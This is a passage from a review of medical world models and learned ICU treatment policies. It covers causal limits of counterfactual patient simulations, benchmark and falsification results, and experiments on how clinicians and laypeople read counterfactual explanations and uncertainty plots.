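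Feng and colleagues name two conditions for moving from one kind of prediction to the other. Sequential exchangeability means that no confounding remains among patients with the same recorded history. It fails when doctors act on things they do not write down, such as an impression of frailty or a family's wishes. Positivity means that patients with any given history have some chance of receiving every treatment. It fails when a protocol leaves no choice. For example, if every patient whose creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) exceeds 3.0 gets dialysis, the records contain no patients above that level who went without it.

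Forecasting alone is hard to test properly. In *ICare-DT*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a "digital twin" of intensive-care patients, a model that updates every hour as new measurements arrive. They trained it on 140,473 stays to predict when heart rate, breathing rate and two measures of blood oxygen would cross the average level. Forecasts made later in a stay are usually better simply because they are closer to the event. To separate this effect from the value of new data, the researchers also ran the model on records whose recent hours were blank or came from a similar patient.

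The patient's own new measurements improved the forecasts in all 12 test settings. Compared with leaving those hours blank, they raised AUROC by 0.08 to 0.15, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking of patients by risk. In a second hospital database, the updated forecasts beat the early ones in 8 of 9 settings, but they beat simply using the patient's last measured value as the forecast in only one and did worse than it in two. A real gain in forecasting can therefore come mostly from knowing the patient's condition an hour earlier, which doesn't show what a drug would do.

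### Effects written into real records

Nobody can observe the true effect of a treatment on one patient, so researchers sometimes test methods on semi-synthetic benchmarks. They add simulated doses and a response of known size to real patient records, then check whether a method can recover that response.

Li and colleagues did this with phenylephrine, a vasopressor, and a heart rate response of at most 11.25 beats per minute. Each of 400 patients received simulated doses in a varying pattern over two days, then none for 36 hours. They asked how the patient's heart rate would differ between steady dosing and no dosing from that point. A patient's response to the earlier doses offered a clue, but no patient in the data had received the steady dosing.

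None of the 16 standard methods predicted the differences between patients better than assuming that the drug had the same effect on everyone. These methods included the Causal Transformer and G-Net, both designed to predict patients' courses under alternative treatments. Predictions from two of the 16 correlated somewhat with the true effects, but in two of the three datasets they varied well over twice as much as the effects did. Another method, which the researchers had given the form of the simulated response, explained 30 to 40 percent of the variation from the same records. The records therefore contained usable information, but the standard methods could not extract it without being given that form.

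How often staff measure something also limits what anyone can learn about it. Recorded heart rate changed in 57 percent of hours, and recorded creatinine in only 4 percent. Even statistical models trained on the true effects for creatinine could not reliably recover those effects from records with realistic gaps. A plot can still show a smooth creatinine line under a new treatment.

This benchmark is hard because it tests methods on treatment that nobody in the data received, and it cannot show whether they would have worked for treatment closer to what patients did receive. Its realism is also uncertain. The records passed a check that used a classifier to distinguish them from real ones, but the same check did not detect the change when the researchers raised every heart rate by 15 beats per minute, more than the largest effect they were trying to detect. The researchers did not use the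 benchmark on their own model's simulated courses. On an older benchmark, average treatment effects estimated from an earlier version of those simulations were less accurate than guessing zero every time.

Results are better when the treatments are familiar and doctors' choices do not distort the data. *Admissible Diffusion for Multimodal Interventional Trajectories* (Han, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested a model called ADMIT on a tumour simulator in which dosing did not depend on tumour size. ADMIT predicted how tumours would respond to the same total dose given evenly, mostly at the start, or with a temporary reduction in the middle. Its errors were lower than those from assuming that timing made no difference, by 78 percent when most of the drug came early and by 69 percent with the temporary reduction. Its training data had included similar dose levels and changes.

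The same experiment shows that a better forecast can come with a worse estimate of the treatment's effect. When Han and colleagues added an estimate of how much drug remained in the body, the model predicted tumour size more accurately, but its estimate of the benefit of a higher dose fell from 96 percent of the true benefit to between 80 and 89 percent. On a trajectory plot, the benefit is the gap between two lines, and that gap can become less accurate even as both lines move closer to the truth.

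### Predictions that the records can rule out

Unlike benchmarks, which test methods on invented effects, falsification tests a particular simulator against real patients' records, and it works even when confounding is present. The test checks whether the simulator's prediction falls outside the widest range of results that the records allow.

Suppose 60 percent of patients in some group received a treatment, and 80 percent of those survived. If everyone had received it, the survivors would have included at least the 48 percent of the whole group who took it and lived. The 40 percent who got something else might all have died on it or all have survived, so total survival must lie between 48 and 88 percent. A simulator that predicts 95 percent is wrong, whatever the doctors' reasons for their choices. In general, if a share p of patients got the treatment and a share m of those survived, the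 limits are

p × m and p × m + (1 − p).

Cornish and colleagues extended limits of this kind to sequences of treatments and used them to test digital twins. They tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body, against the records of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III and ruled out a number of its predictions. Developers can use the limits to find which measurements the simulator gets wrong and for which patients.

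The test has little power when a learned policy recommends treatments that few patients received. In the state that Ji and colleagues examined, 6 of 632 patients received the recommended dose, and all six survived. If all 632 had received it, survival could have been anywhere from 1 to 100 percent, so almost any prediction would pass. Long treatment sequences have the same problem because so few patients follow any one of them to the end. A simulator that passes may be accurate, or too few patients may have received the treatments to show that its predictions are wrong.

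### Patient simulators and medical world models in 2026

By 2026, many researchers had moved from tables of states to large neural networks that generate whole patient records. These networks are often called medical world models, after the term for systems that learn how an environment changes in response to actions. For the review *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition. They describe most current work as retrospective, limited to one task or not yet tested in patients, and warn that better generators also make it easier to produce patient trajectories that look right but are medically wrong. Another review, *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), adds that realistic output does not imply that a model has learned what actions do.

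*Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (Akagi, Seki and colleagues, 2026) describes one such simulator from the University of Tokyo Hospital, a network trained on the records of more than 300,000 patients to predict the next entry in a record, much as a language model predicts the next word. The researchers took patients admitted with COVID-19 in 2023, raised one value in each patient's record, either age, C-reactive protein (CRP, a marker of inflammation) or creatinine, and simulated the next seven days 256 times.

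The study checked its results against nine expected patterns, such as more deaths at older ages, because it could not check them against the truth. Six of the nine appeared clearly. Raising CRP increased deaths, long stays and prescriptions of the antiviral remdesivir. Raising age increased deaths but had no consistent effect on remdesivir or length of stay, and worse kidney function did not clearly lengthen stays.

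The remdesivir result reflects doctors' prescribing habits, which the model learned along with the course of the disease. High CRP does not cause a prescription by itself, but doctors prescribe more when patients look sicker. The simulations describe what usually follows in the records of patients with high CRP. That is useful for forecasting, but it does not establish that a drug which lowered CRP would prevent deaths. Akagi and colleagues also compared the simulated rates with rates in the real data, which makes it harder to separate the effect of a changed fact from any general error in the simulator. This is less of a worry because larger changes tended to produce larger effects.

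Changing a treatment in such a model is also difficult because hospital treatments come in groups. In *Intervention Granularity Matters*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 945,707 patient-hours and found, for example, that twenty dialysis machine settings appear only in hours with dialysis, so adding one of them to the record of a patient who is not on dialysis describes an hour that never happens. They then studied 1,019 moments when doctors put a patient on a ventilator, and for each they either changed a single ventilator setting or copied the full set from a similar real patient.

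Changing the full set of settings moved the model's prediction for the next hour more than changing any single setting did. In the model's internal measure, the oxygen setting alone moved the prediction by 3.1 percent and the full set moved it by 4.9 percent. Wang and colleagues state that this measures how strongly the model responds, not whether the response is correct. The test can expose a model that ignores treatment, which would be useless for a counterfactual plot, but a model that reacted strongly and wrongly would pass.

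### What plausibility ratings measure

The true course under a different treatment is unknown, so several groups have asked clinicians whether simulated courses look believable. *InterGenEHR+* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator built from the records of 874 patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A clinician describes a scenario, such as a sudden drop in blood oxygen, and the program produces a matching course. Four clinicians rated courses for ten scenarios on five questions. Average scores ranged from 3.68 to 4.20 out of 5, and plausibility averaged 4.10.

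These scores are good, but the clinicians often disagreed. When asked whether a course was physiologically possible, two clinicians gave the same score only 38 percent of the time. Scores on that question averaged 4.20, with a spread of 0.65. If the spread describes individual scores, a mix of 13 percent threes, 54 percent fours and 33 percent fives would produce both figures, and two people scoring at random in those proportions would agree about 42 percent of the time. The clinicians may have shared a favourable general impression without being able to tell a better course from a worse one.

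Yang and colleagues report no ratings of real courses for comparison. In a separate test, a classifier distinguished the output of the same type of generator from real records with an average accuracy of 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, although accuracy varied widely between runs. The generated records therefore differed detectably from real ones, but the differences may or may not matter to a clinician.

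A study of health coaching separates persuasiveness from plausibility more clearly. Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data from about 100,000 people who wore fitness trackers, then used it to project how a person's heart rate, sleep and other measurements would change over 12 weeks of more walking, sleep or exercise. A language model wrote two coaching plans for each of 49 cases, one using only the person's past data and the other also using the projections. Five clinicians rated every plan without knowing which ones used the projections.

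The clinicians approved of how the plan contrasted the benefits of change with carrying on as before in 92.2 percent of ratings for plans with projections and 7.8 percent for plans without them. They judged the plan biologically plausible over 12 weeks in 86.1 percent of ratings with projections and 81.6 percent without. Ratings for the accuracy of the plans' claims about physiology were nearly the same, at 97.1 and 97.6 percent.

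The large gap was nearly guaranteed, since the other plans had no projected future to contrast with the present. It shows that projections make the argument for a plan much more convincing. The small gap concerns whether the promised changes could really happen in the body, and clinicians thought the projected gains were too optimistic for some high-risk people. Lifestyle coaches preferred the plans with projections 71 percent of the time and expected people to stick to them better. They found these plans realistic and not overwhelming in 98.8 percent of ratings, compared with 82.9 percent for the other plans. But nobody followed any of the plans, so the study cannot show whether any of the projected improvements would have happened.

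Even unanimous approval from clinicians would not establish that the model is accurate, because they judge one course at a time, and a model's errors often lie in how frequently each course occurs. If a patient has a 40 percent chance of surviving on some treatment and the plot shows five recoveries out of five, each recovery may be believable, but the plot is misleading because it leaves out the deaths. Ratings also depend on what clinicians have seen, which is mostly usual care, so they are least reliable for the unfamiliar treatments that a learned policy is supposed to discover.

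### Trials of learned policies

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. It assigns patients to the policy at random, so the two groups differ only by chance in frailty, family wishes and everything else that the records omit. Patients in the policy group also receive the treatments the policy recommends, even those that were rarely given before.

Very few learned policies have come near this stage. Sivaraman and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had yet evaluated the AI Clinician prospectively in a clinical setting. The OVISS (Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock) study, which Kalimouttou and colleagues published in 2025, was a retrospective analysis of patient records, though its name might suggest a trial. Its learned rule would have started vasopressin, a second drug for raising blood pressure, in 87 percent of patients, whereas doctors had started it in 31 percent.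 This gap means that many patients' care did not match the rule. The estimated benefit came from off-policy evaluation and from comparing patients whose care did and did not match the rule, so it depends on the same assumptions as the AI Clinician's.

In a feasibility trial reported in 2023, 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes received insulin doses on the advice of a system called RL-DITR. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and none had severe hypoglycaemia. This is evidence that doctors can use such a system without obvious harm. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the system caused the improvement. Glucose often falls when people with poorly controlled diabetes come into hospital and staff start adjusting their insulin.

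Insulin dosing is also easier to test than sepsis treatment. Staff measure glucose several times a day, so they can spot a wrong prediction within hours and correct the next dose. A sepsis trial that uses 90-day survival as its outcome gets only one result per patient, after three months. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in survival from 60 to 70 percent, the trial would need about 350 patients in each group, and far more to detect a smaller benefit.

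A trial could test the plots as well as the policy if researchers saved the rollouts before treatment began. For patients in the policy group, a rollout is an ordinary forecast. If the model gave 200 of them an 80 percent chance of surviving 90 days, about 160 should be alive at that point. Researchers could compare lengths of stay and blood pressures in the same way. The policy might well save lives even though its rollouts were badly wrong, for instance because simulated patients left intensive care too early. Average benefit depends on choosing better treatments than doctors do, and a model can do that without predicting the course of recovery correctly.

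Saved forecasts would let researchers check rollouts for groups of patients, but not a counterfactual conditioned on the death of a particular patient. In the earlier example of treatments A and B, even a trial that measured both survival rates exactly could only place the chance that B would have saved the man who died on A between 25 and 100 percent.

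## Laboratory experiments: how people read plots of possible futures

Readers can misinterpret even an accurate rollout. Psychologists and computer scientists study such misreadings by showing people an explanation or a forecast and then asking questions with known answers. Most of their participants were students or online workers, and none of the experiments below used a plot of a patient's trajectory, so how far each result applies to clinicians is a matter of judgement.

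### Watching a program in unfamiliar places

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, wanted to help people predict how a program trained by reinforcement learning would behave somewhere new. They used a grid of four connected rooms, where the program had learned to reach a goal from one room but usually failed from another. Anyone who watched it only from its usual room would keep seeing it succeed, so the researchers steered it to places all over the grid, let it continue on its own and recorded what it did.

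They call these recordings counterfactual because each one shows what the program would do if it were somewhere else. The recordings came from the world the program acts in, so unlike a patient's rollout, they contained no errors about what follows each action.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each watched ten recordings and then answered ten questions. In one task, they saw the program start in a room where it usually failed and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. In the other, they predicted whether it would succeed.

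| Recordings the participants watched | Chose the right video (10 people per group) | Predicted success or failure correctly (17 to 21 people per group) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones from the usual room | 4% | 63% |
| Moments when the program was most certain of its next move | 15% | 64% |
| Recordings after steering | 36% | 69% |

Guessing would get 33.3 percent right in the video task, so the exact score of 36.38 percent for the steered recordings is barely above chance. With about 100 answers in that group, sampling error alone is roughly nine points in either direction. The differences in the other task were not statistically significant.

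Random guessing would have been right a third of the time, so participants who scored 4 percent had learned something false. One of the two wrong videos showed a program that always reached the goal, and people who had just watched ten successes probably chose it. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed that a program that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

Clinicians know far more about patients than these workers knew about the grid, and each group had only ten people. But clinicians can't tell from their medical knowledge which plots a developer left out. If they see the policy only on common kinds of patients, they could easily expect it to do as well on rare ones, where its recommendations have little support.

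### Adding the reasons, or the expected situation

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested a display closer to a trajectory plot. Their method, COViz, produces short videos of a program driving a car along a highway. A red outline shows where the car would have gone if the program had taken its second-best action and then driven on as usual. Three programs gave different weights to speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane, and participants had to work out which of these each program weighted more heavily.

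Some participants instead saw bar charts of the reward the program predicted from each of these sources, and others saw both. In the first study, 115 people each used one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people each used all three.

| What participants saw | Average score, first study | Average score, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos | 31% | not tested |
| Videos with the alternative course | 42% | 40% |
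| Bar charts | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The videos show what each action leads to, and the bars show why the program chooses one of them. Like the videos, a plot of a patient's simulated course doesn't show why one treatment is chosen, because it omits the survival the model predicts for each available treatment. Printing those predictions next to the paths might help clinicians too, since they can't work them out from medical knowledge. None of these studies tested this with clinicians.

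Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. In the second study, 57 percent ranked the videos first and 53 percent ranked the combination last, although participants scored best with the combination. In the first study, people who saw the ordinary videos reported the highest satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, and had the lowest scores, but the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant. A hospital that chose a display by asking clinicians which one they liked could easily choose one that helps them less.

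The scores also depended on which moments the researchers showed. They had picked the moments where the two courses ended with the largest difference in expected reward. At less informative moments, neither the videos nor the bars alone raised scores above chance.

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested similar pairs of real and alternative courses on a neural network in place of human readers. The network learned from the pairs, so they contain usable information, but a person may not be able to extract it.

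A different kind of explanation shows the situation the program was prepared for. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained programs to make coffee in a simple video game, then moved, blocked or removed objects so that the programs failed. All 70 participants watched the failures, along with four still images from each. For 37 of them, each still was paired with a generated image of the scene the program had expected. All participants had to identify the cause by choosing an object and a description of what had happened to it, with a one in 16 chance of guessing correctly.

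The extra images raised the share of correct answers from 27 to 65 percent, and participants took no more time. The hardest case was the removal of an object that the recipe did not need. With the images, 27 percent of participants diagnosed it, compared with 3 percent without them.

Ji and colleagues' patient plot already makes a version of this comparison by showing the patient's own readings beside his cluster's medians. But it leaves out diagnoses, so it could not show that a man had lung cancer and most of his cluster did not. A short list of the cluster's common diagnoses might have revealed this difference. That suggestion is an inference from a coffee-making game, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of this kind only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

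Clinicians would also face a harder task than Singh and colleagues' participants, who knew that something had gone wrong and chose the cause from a short list. A clinician reading a patient plot first has to suspect an error, and more explanation may make that less likely. Participants who saw the extra images reported more trust in the system, although the program had failed in every scenario they watched. They may have been trusting the error reports, which had become more useful, but a clinician could go from trusting a clear plot to trusting the policy behind it.

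### Feeling helped and predicting correctly

Most research on counterfactual explanations concerns single decisions by a program. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) defines these explanations as statements of how the input would have to change for the program to decide differently. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank's program would have approved a smaller loan. The bank can check this by running the program again with the smaller amount. A trajectory plot shows what would happen in a patient's body, and nobody can check that by treating the same patient again from the same starting point. Experiments on explanations of a program's decisions can therefore show whether people understand the program, but not whether they can tell when it is wrong about the world.

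In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) showed 177 participants an app's decisions. For half of them, the app judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. For the other half, it judged whether a chemical was safe to handle, using the same numbers under unfamiliar labels. Participants read 16 decisions, each with an explanation, and rated how helpful the explanation was. Then they predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases.

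One group got counterfactual explanations, such as that someone would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. The other got causal explanations, such as that he was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach. People rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but those who got them predicted the app's decisions no better than the other group. Average accuracy was 66 percent for alcohol and 56 percent for chemicals, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

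Byrne's (2026) review in *Imaginative Thought* finds across several studies that counterfactual explanations help people predict a system's decisions better than no explanation does, but that causal explanations help about as much. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions but did not reliably make them more confident. Clinicians' statements that a plot helped them are thus weak evidence that they understood the model, and a test should ask them to predict the model's recommendation or expected outcome for a new patient.

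Celar and Byrne's second experiment is closer to clinical work because its 173 new participants decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Here, counterfactual explanations did lead to more accurate decisions overall, though causal explanations did better in 6 of the 16 cases. People did better after counterfactual explanations when the right answer was that it was safe, and after causal ones when it was unsafe. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more force when it mentions the bad outcome.

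A plot that shows five simulated survivals beside a real death uses a good outcome to explain a bad one, which was the less effective combination in this experiment. This suggests that stating what the patient died of might work better. The evidence is thin, because one-sentence explanations about drinking differ in many ways from a plot of vital signs.

The last two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, reversed all the app's decisions so that it was always wrong. This also reversed the pattern for familiar and unfamiliar subjects, as people now found the explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals and agreed with the app less often about alcohol. They knew enough about drinking to resist a claim that someone was under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach, but not enough about chemicals to resist a false claim about them.

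This is reassuring for clinicians reading about familiar treatments, and it fits how Ji and colleagues spotted patients leaving intensive care on vasopressors. It is less reassuring for an unusual dose in a rare state, where even an expert has seen few similar cases. It is also easier to notice that an app is always wrong than that a model is wrong about one patient in ten.

### Persuasion and blame

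Counterfactual explanations can also change people's decisions without necessarily improving them. Byrne describes experiments, not yet published, that used a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. People choose between two programs. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain program. When the same programs are described by the number of deaths, most choose the gamble.

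After making their choice, participants learned that an AI system recommended the opposite. About a fifth to a quarter switched, compared with about half when the advice came from a human expert. Between a third and nearly half switched when the AI recommendation included an explanation that the outcome in previous cases would have been worse under the participant's choice. A causal explanation, that past outcomes had been good because of the recommended program, did not increase switching.

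Both programs save 200 people on average, since a third of 600 is 200, so switching did not raise the expected number of lives saved. Participants switched because of a claim about past cases that they could not check. A rollout presents clinicians with a similar claim in much more detail. Clinicians have more reason than these participants to question it, because they can look at the patient's notes and are responsible for the result. They may therefore be harder to persuade, but we cannot tell from the experiments by how much.

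A visible alternative also affects what people count as the cause. In one study that Byrne reviews, a runner takes a painkiller, suffers side effects and narrowly loses a race. People gave the painkiller a stronger causal role when they knew of an alternative without side effects, and a weaker one when the alternative had the same side effects. In another study, a drunk driver hits a man who has taken an unusual route home. People named the drunk driver as the cause, but when they imagined how the crash could have been avoided, they changed the man's route.

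When people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they tend to change things that someone controlled. The doctors treating the man with lung cancer controlled his fluids and vasopressors but not his tumour, and the plot shows him surviving under different doses. A reader could easily conclude that the doses he received killed him. The plot's only evidence for this is associations in past records, which confounding may have distorted. None of these experiments tested whether readers of such a plot draw that conclusion, but the plot suggests it, which could weaken a warning about confounding in the caption.

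### Single lines and shaded bands

Weather forecasters face the same design problem as developers of patient plots. A hurricane forecast comes from many simulated tracks, and forecasters can either draw a sample of the tracks or summarise them as a shaded cone that widens with time. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) compared how students at the University of Utah, few of whom had experienced a hurricane, interpreted the two displays.

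In the first experiment, 179 students judged how large or how strong a storm would be when it reached an oil rig. The cone represents only uncertainty about the storm's path, and it widens because forecasts get worse further ahead. Yet 70 percent of those who saw the cone agreed that the display showed the hurricane growing, compared with 39 percent of those who saw separate tracks. Students who saw the cone also gave higher estimates of the storm's size and strength at the centre of the forecast.

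Separate tracks caused a different mistake. In the second experiment, 43 students saw two rigs about 100 kilometres apart and chose which would suffer more damage. The correct answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast, where the tracks are densest. Students wrongly chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when a track happened to cross the nearer one, and in 304 of 688 when a track crossed the farther one. The researchers estimated statistically that correct choices fell from 99.7 to 64 percent.

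The tracks are only a sample, so another run of the same forecast would have put them in slightly different places. A repeat of the experiment found the same error in 35 students, who could also answer that the damage would be equal. Among answers that picked one rig, the estimated share of correct choices fell to 55 percent when a track crossed the farther rig.

Clinicians know more statistics than most students, but they may still misread these plots. Padilla and colleagues cite earlier research in which even trained experts misread error bars, a simpler display than either of these. Clinicians do have the advantage of knowing how blood pressure behaves, so they would probably question a line that looked physically impossible.

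The two mistakes suggest two ways to misread a patient plot, though nobody tested either in these experiments. With five separate lines, a reader may give too much weight to where each one happens to go. If none ends in a red cross, death may seem hardly possible, just as a rig between two tracks seemed safer than it was. With a shaded band around blood pressure, a reader may think a widening band means the patient is becoming unstable, when it only means the model's prediction is less certain.

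In intensive care, some simulated patients may recover while others deteriorate, and the middle of the band may then describe neither group. Rollouts also stop when the patient leaves intensive care or dies, so the band at 60 hours would cover only those who remain. It could narrow or shift simply because the others have dropped out.

### What five survival markers allow

Some of the uncertainty behind five green markers is easy to calculate. Let d be the risk of death that the model gives a patient under the policy. The chance that five independent rollouts all end in survival is (1 − d)⁵. To find the highest risk that this result leaves open at the 95 percent level, set the chance to 5 percent and solve for d:

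(1 − d)⁵ = 0.05

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

Five survivals out of five are therefore compatible with a model death risk of up to 45 percent. At that risk, one plot in 20 would still show five green markers. This bound is one-sided, so it limits only how high the risk could be. If one of the five rollouts ends in death, the bound rises to about 66 percent.

More rollouts reduce this uncertainty quickly:

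| Rollouts, all ending in survival | Highest model death risk still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The bound does not hold if someone picks plots because all their markers are green. If the model gave 1,000 patients a 40 percent risk of death, about 78 of their plots would show five survivals. A reader who saw only those 78 could not tell that the other 922 each showed at least one death.

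When the transition model is a table, as the AI Clinician's is, a computer can calculate the predicted risk exactly instead of sampling paths. Printing that number beside the plot would remove the sampling error. The number could still be badly wrong, because the model may not describe the patient accurately.

The unusual dose that all six recorded patients survived shows the difference. A model that estimated survival directly from those six would give a death risk of zero, and every rollout would end in a green marker, whether the computer drew five or a million. But the same formula applied to the six real patients gives

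1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39,

so their survival is compatible with a true risk of up to 39 percent. Only more patients could lower that figure, and they would not remove any confounding.

### Other ways to draw the prediction

Designers could change the plot in several ways, each aimed at a different problem.

| Display | What it would help with | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Share of simulated patients recovered, in treatment or dead at each time | Sampling error and undue attention to single lines | Errors in the model |
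| Range of outcomes across several models | False precision from relying on one model | Errors that all the models share, such as confounding |
| Count of similar patients who received the treatment | Thin support | Confounding, and patients whom the clustering wrongly treats as similar |

Lally and colleagues drew the first kind of chart for a simulated sepsis patient. A chart drawn from thousands of rollouts has almost no sampling error, and no single path stands out. It would be more useful if it also showed the recorded shares for real patients from the same state. In Ji and colleagues' replication, many simulated patients left within hours, and plotting the simulated and recorded curves side by side would have made the mismatch obvious.

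The chart would also hide other faults that a clinician can find only in an individual path, such as a simulated patient leaving intensive care while still on a vasopressor, which was one of the clearest signs that the model was wrong. It therefore makes sense to use the shares to communicate risk and keep a few paths for checking the model. Drawing hundreds of paths would not serve both purposes because, as Padilla and colleagues warn, lines that are too close together become hard to tell apart.

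Showing the paths one at a time in an animation might stop any one line from dominating. The COViz videos do not test this because each shows only one alternative course.

A range across models is the most honest display when the answer depends on causal assumptions, but readers may misunderstand it. Suppose a plot gives one patient's chance of survival as 25 to 70 percent. The range reflects different causal assumptions about that patient, and it gives no reason to think 47 percent is more likely than 30. A clinician might instead read it as variation between patients or assume that the middle is most likely. The students' trouble with the hurricane cone suggests that a caption should explain in words what the range means.

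The count is the simplest addition, and readers need no statistical training to understand it. For the woman recovering from heart surgery, a label at the first simulated dose could have read "6 of 632 similar patients received this treatment". Since a path passes through several states, the plot would need a count at each step, or at least the smallest count along the path. A designer could also fade the line where few similar patients received the treatment. A large count could look like an endorsement, even though 160 doctors may have given a treatment for reasons that the records omit.

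Using all of these at once would make the plot crowded. In Amitai and colleagues' experiments, the combined display worked best even though most people ranked it last. However, it combined only two things. Researchers could compare versions by asking clinicians to state the model's predicted risk and to pick out the paths with the least support, since both questions have known answers.

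## Think-aloud studies and interviews: how clinicians weigh a model against the patient they know

Clinicians can compare a model's display with what they know about the patient and about medicine, whereas participants in a laboratory experiment have little to go on except the display. Researchers can study how clinicians do this by asking them to think aloud while they choose a treatment. In 2023, Sivaraman and colleagues did so with the AI Clinician's recommendations for real sepsis patients. None of their displays showed a simulated trajectory, but one used the same kind of prediction.

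### Four patients and four displays

Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician using the records of 18,143 patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. They recruited 24 intensive care clinicians from one academic hospital system in the eastern United States. Fifteen were attending physicians (the most senior doctors), three were fellows (doctors still in training), and six were advanced practice providers (clinicians who make treatment decisions but are not physicians).

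Each clinician worked through four real patient cases from the database over a video call. They could look through the patient's measurements and treatments up to the moment of the decision. They then chose separately for fluids and vasopressors whether to increase, reduce or maintain the dose. The researchers had picked moments when the model recommended one strategy but doctors had most often used another for patients in the same state.

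The patients came in random order, but the displays always came in this one:

1. no AI advice
2. a sentence giving the recommended doses
3. the sentence and a chart of the five measurements that did most to place the patient in a particular state
4. the sentence and a bar chart of five possible treatments, ranked by the model's score and coloured by how often doctors had given each one to similar patients

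On a seven-point scale, participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with the sentence alone, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positively. The ranked treatments produced smaller gains that were not statistically significant, and participants found cases with this display harder than cases without advice. Because participants always saw the displays in the same order, practice with the tool or tiredness could explain some of these differences.

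Participants' decisions barely changed when they saw the model's advice. They fully agreed with the model about 42 percent of the time with each of the three AI displays, compared with 33 percent when they had not seen its advice. Each percentage covers 24 decisions, so this is about ten agreements compared with eight.

Even those ten may overstate the model's influence. For two of the four patients, its advice matched what most attending physicians in the study chose without it, when doses were classed only as increases or decreases. Of the 72 decisions made with advice, about 30 agreed with the model, and only 6 of those differed from the attending physicians' usual choice. In the other 24 or so, the clinician might well have done the same thing without the AI.

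Agreement with the attending physicians' usual choice was 50 percent with advice and 63 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 63 percent is also inflated because it includes the attending physicians' own decisions without advice, about four per patient, which the researchers had used to determine the usual choice. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that the advice changed some decisions even when clinicians did not follow it.

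### Charts that explained something else

None of the displays showed what the model predicted would happen to the patient next, so the study by Sivaraman and colleagues is only indirect evidence about how clinicians would read a plot of rollouts. They had considered explanation methods designed for reinforcement learning, and noted that these require either a different way of training the policy or an accurate model of how patients' conditions change, which would be needed to predict counterfactual outcomes.

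They used a standard method to explain the clustering instead. For each of the 750 states, they trained a separate program to recognise the patients in it, then calculated which measurements contributed most. The resulting chart explains why the model grouped this patient with certain others, but not why patients in that group should get fluids.

Some clinicians looked for the second explanation anyway. One asked why low blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, would be a reason to start fluids rather than vasopressors, found no answer, and rejected the advice. Another had assumed the model relied on central venous pressure, but saw urea in the chart and spent extra effort guessing where the recommendation came from. They may have been right to be suspicious, but the chart could not have justified even a good recommendation.

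### What a higher score means

The bar chart of ranked treatments is the closest of the four displays to a trajectory plot. One attending physician asked whether a higher score meant that patients "had better outcomes", and then chose the top treatment. Another participant found it convincing to see the outcomes of different decisions "in a similar case". Both seem to have read the scores as a record of earlier patients' outcomes.

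The score is actually the model's estimate of the reward from giving one treatment now and following the learned policy afterwards. It is calculated like the value of a state, except that the first treatment need not be the policy's choice. Only the transition probabilities for the next four hours come directly from patients who received that treatment in that state. The rest of the score assumes that the policy chooses every later treatment, although doctors chose them for the real patients. The average reward over a very large number of rollouts beginning with that treatment would equal this score, so the bar and the rollouts show the same prediction.

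Suppose 100 patients received a treatment. Fifty improved and survived. The other 50 got worse, and doctors saved 20 of them, so 70 survived in all. If the model estimates that its policy would have saved 40 of the 50 who got worse, the score corresponds to 90 percent survival. A clinician who reads that score as a record of outcomes would count 20 more survivors than there were.

Ranking can also make small differences look important. Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that the model often gave several treatments similar values. Without discounting, scores of 80 and 78 would correspond to survival of 90 and 89 percent. That difference is too small to justify overruling a clinician who has a reason to prefer the lower-scoring treatment.

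The colours gave participants some idea of the support for each treatment. One had planned to restart vasopressors but chose fluids after seeing how few doctors had restarted them. Others worried that the colours would teach novices to repeat common mistakes. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), which also asked physicians to think aloud about four sepsis patients, describes a display that shows only doctors' past actions. Nobody could mistake an estimate for a recorded outcome on that display because it shows neither, but it also gives no reason to depart from common practice.

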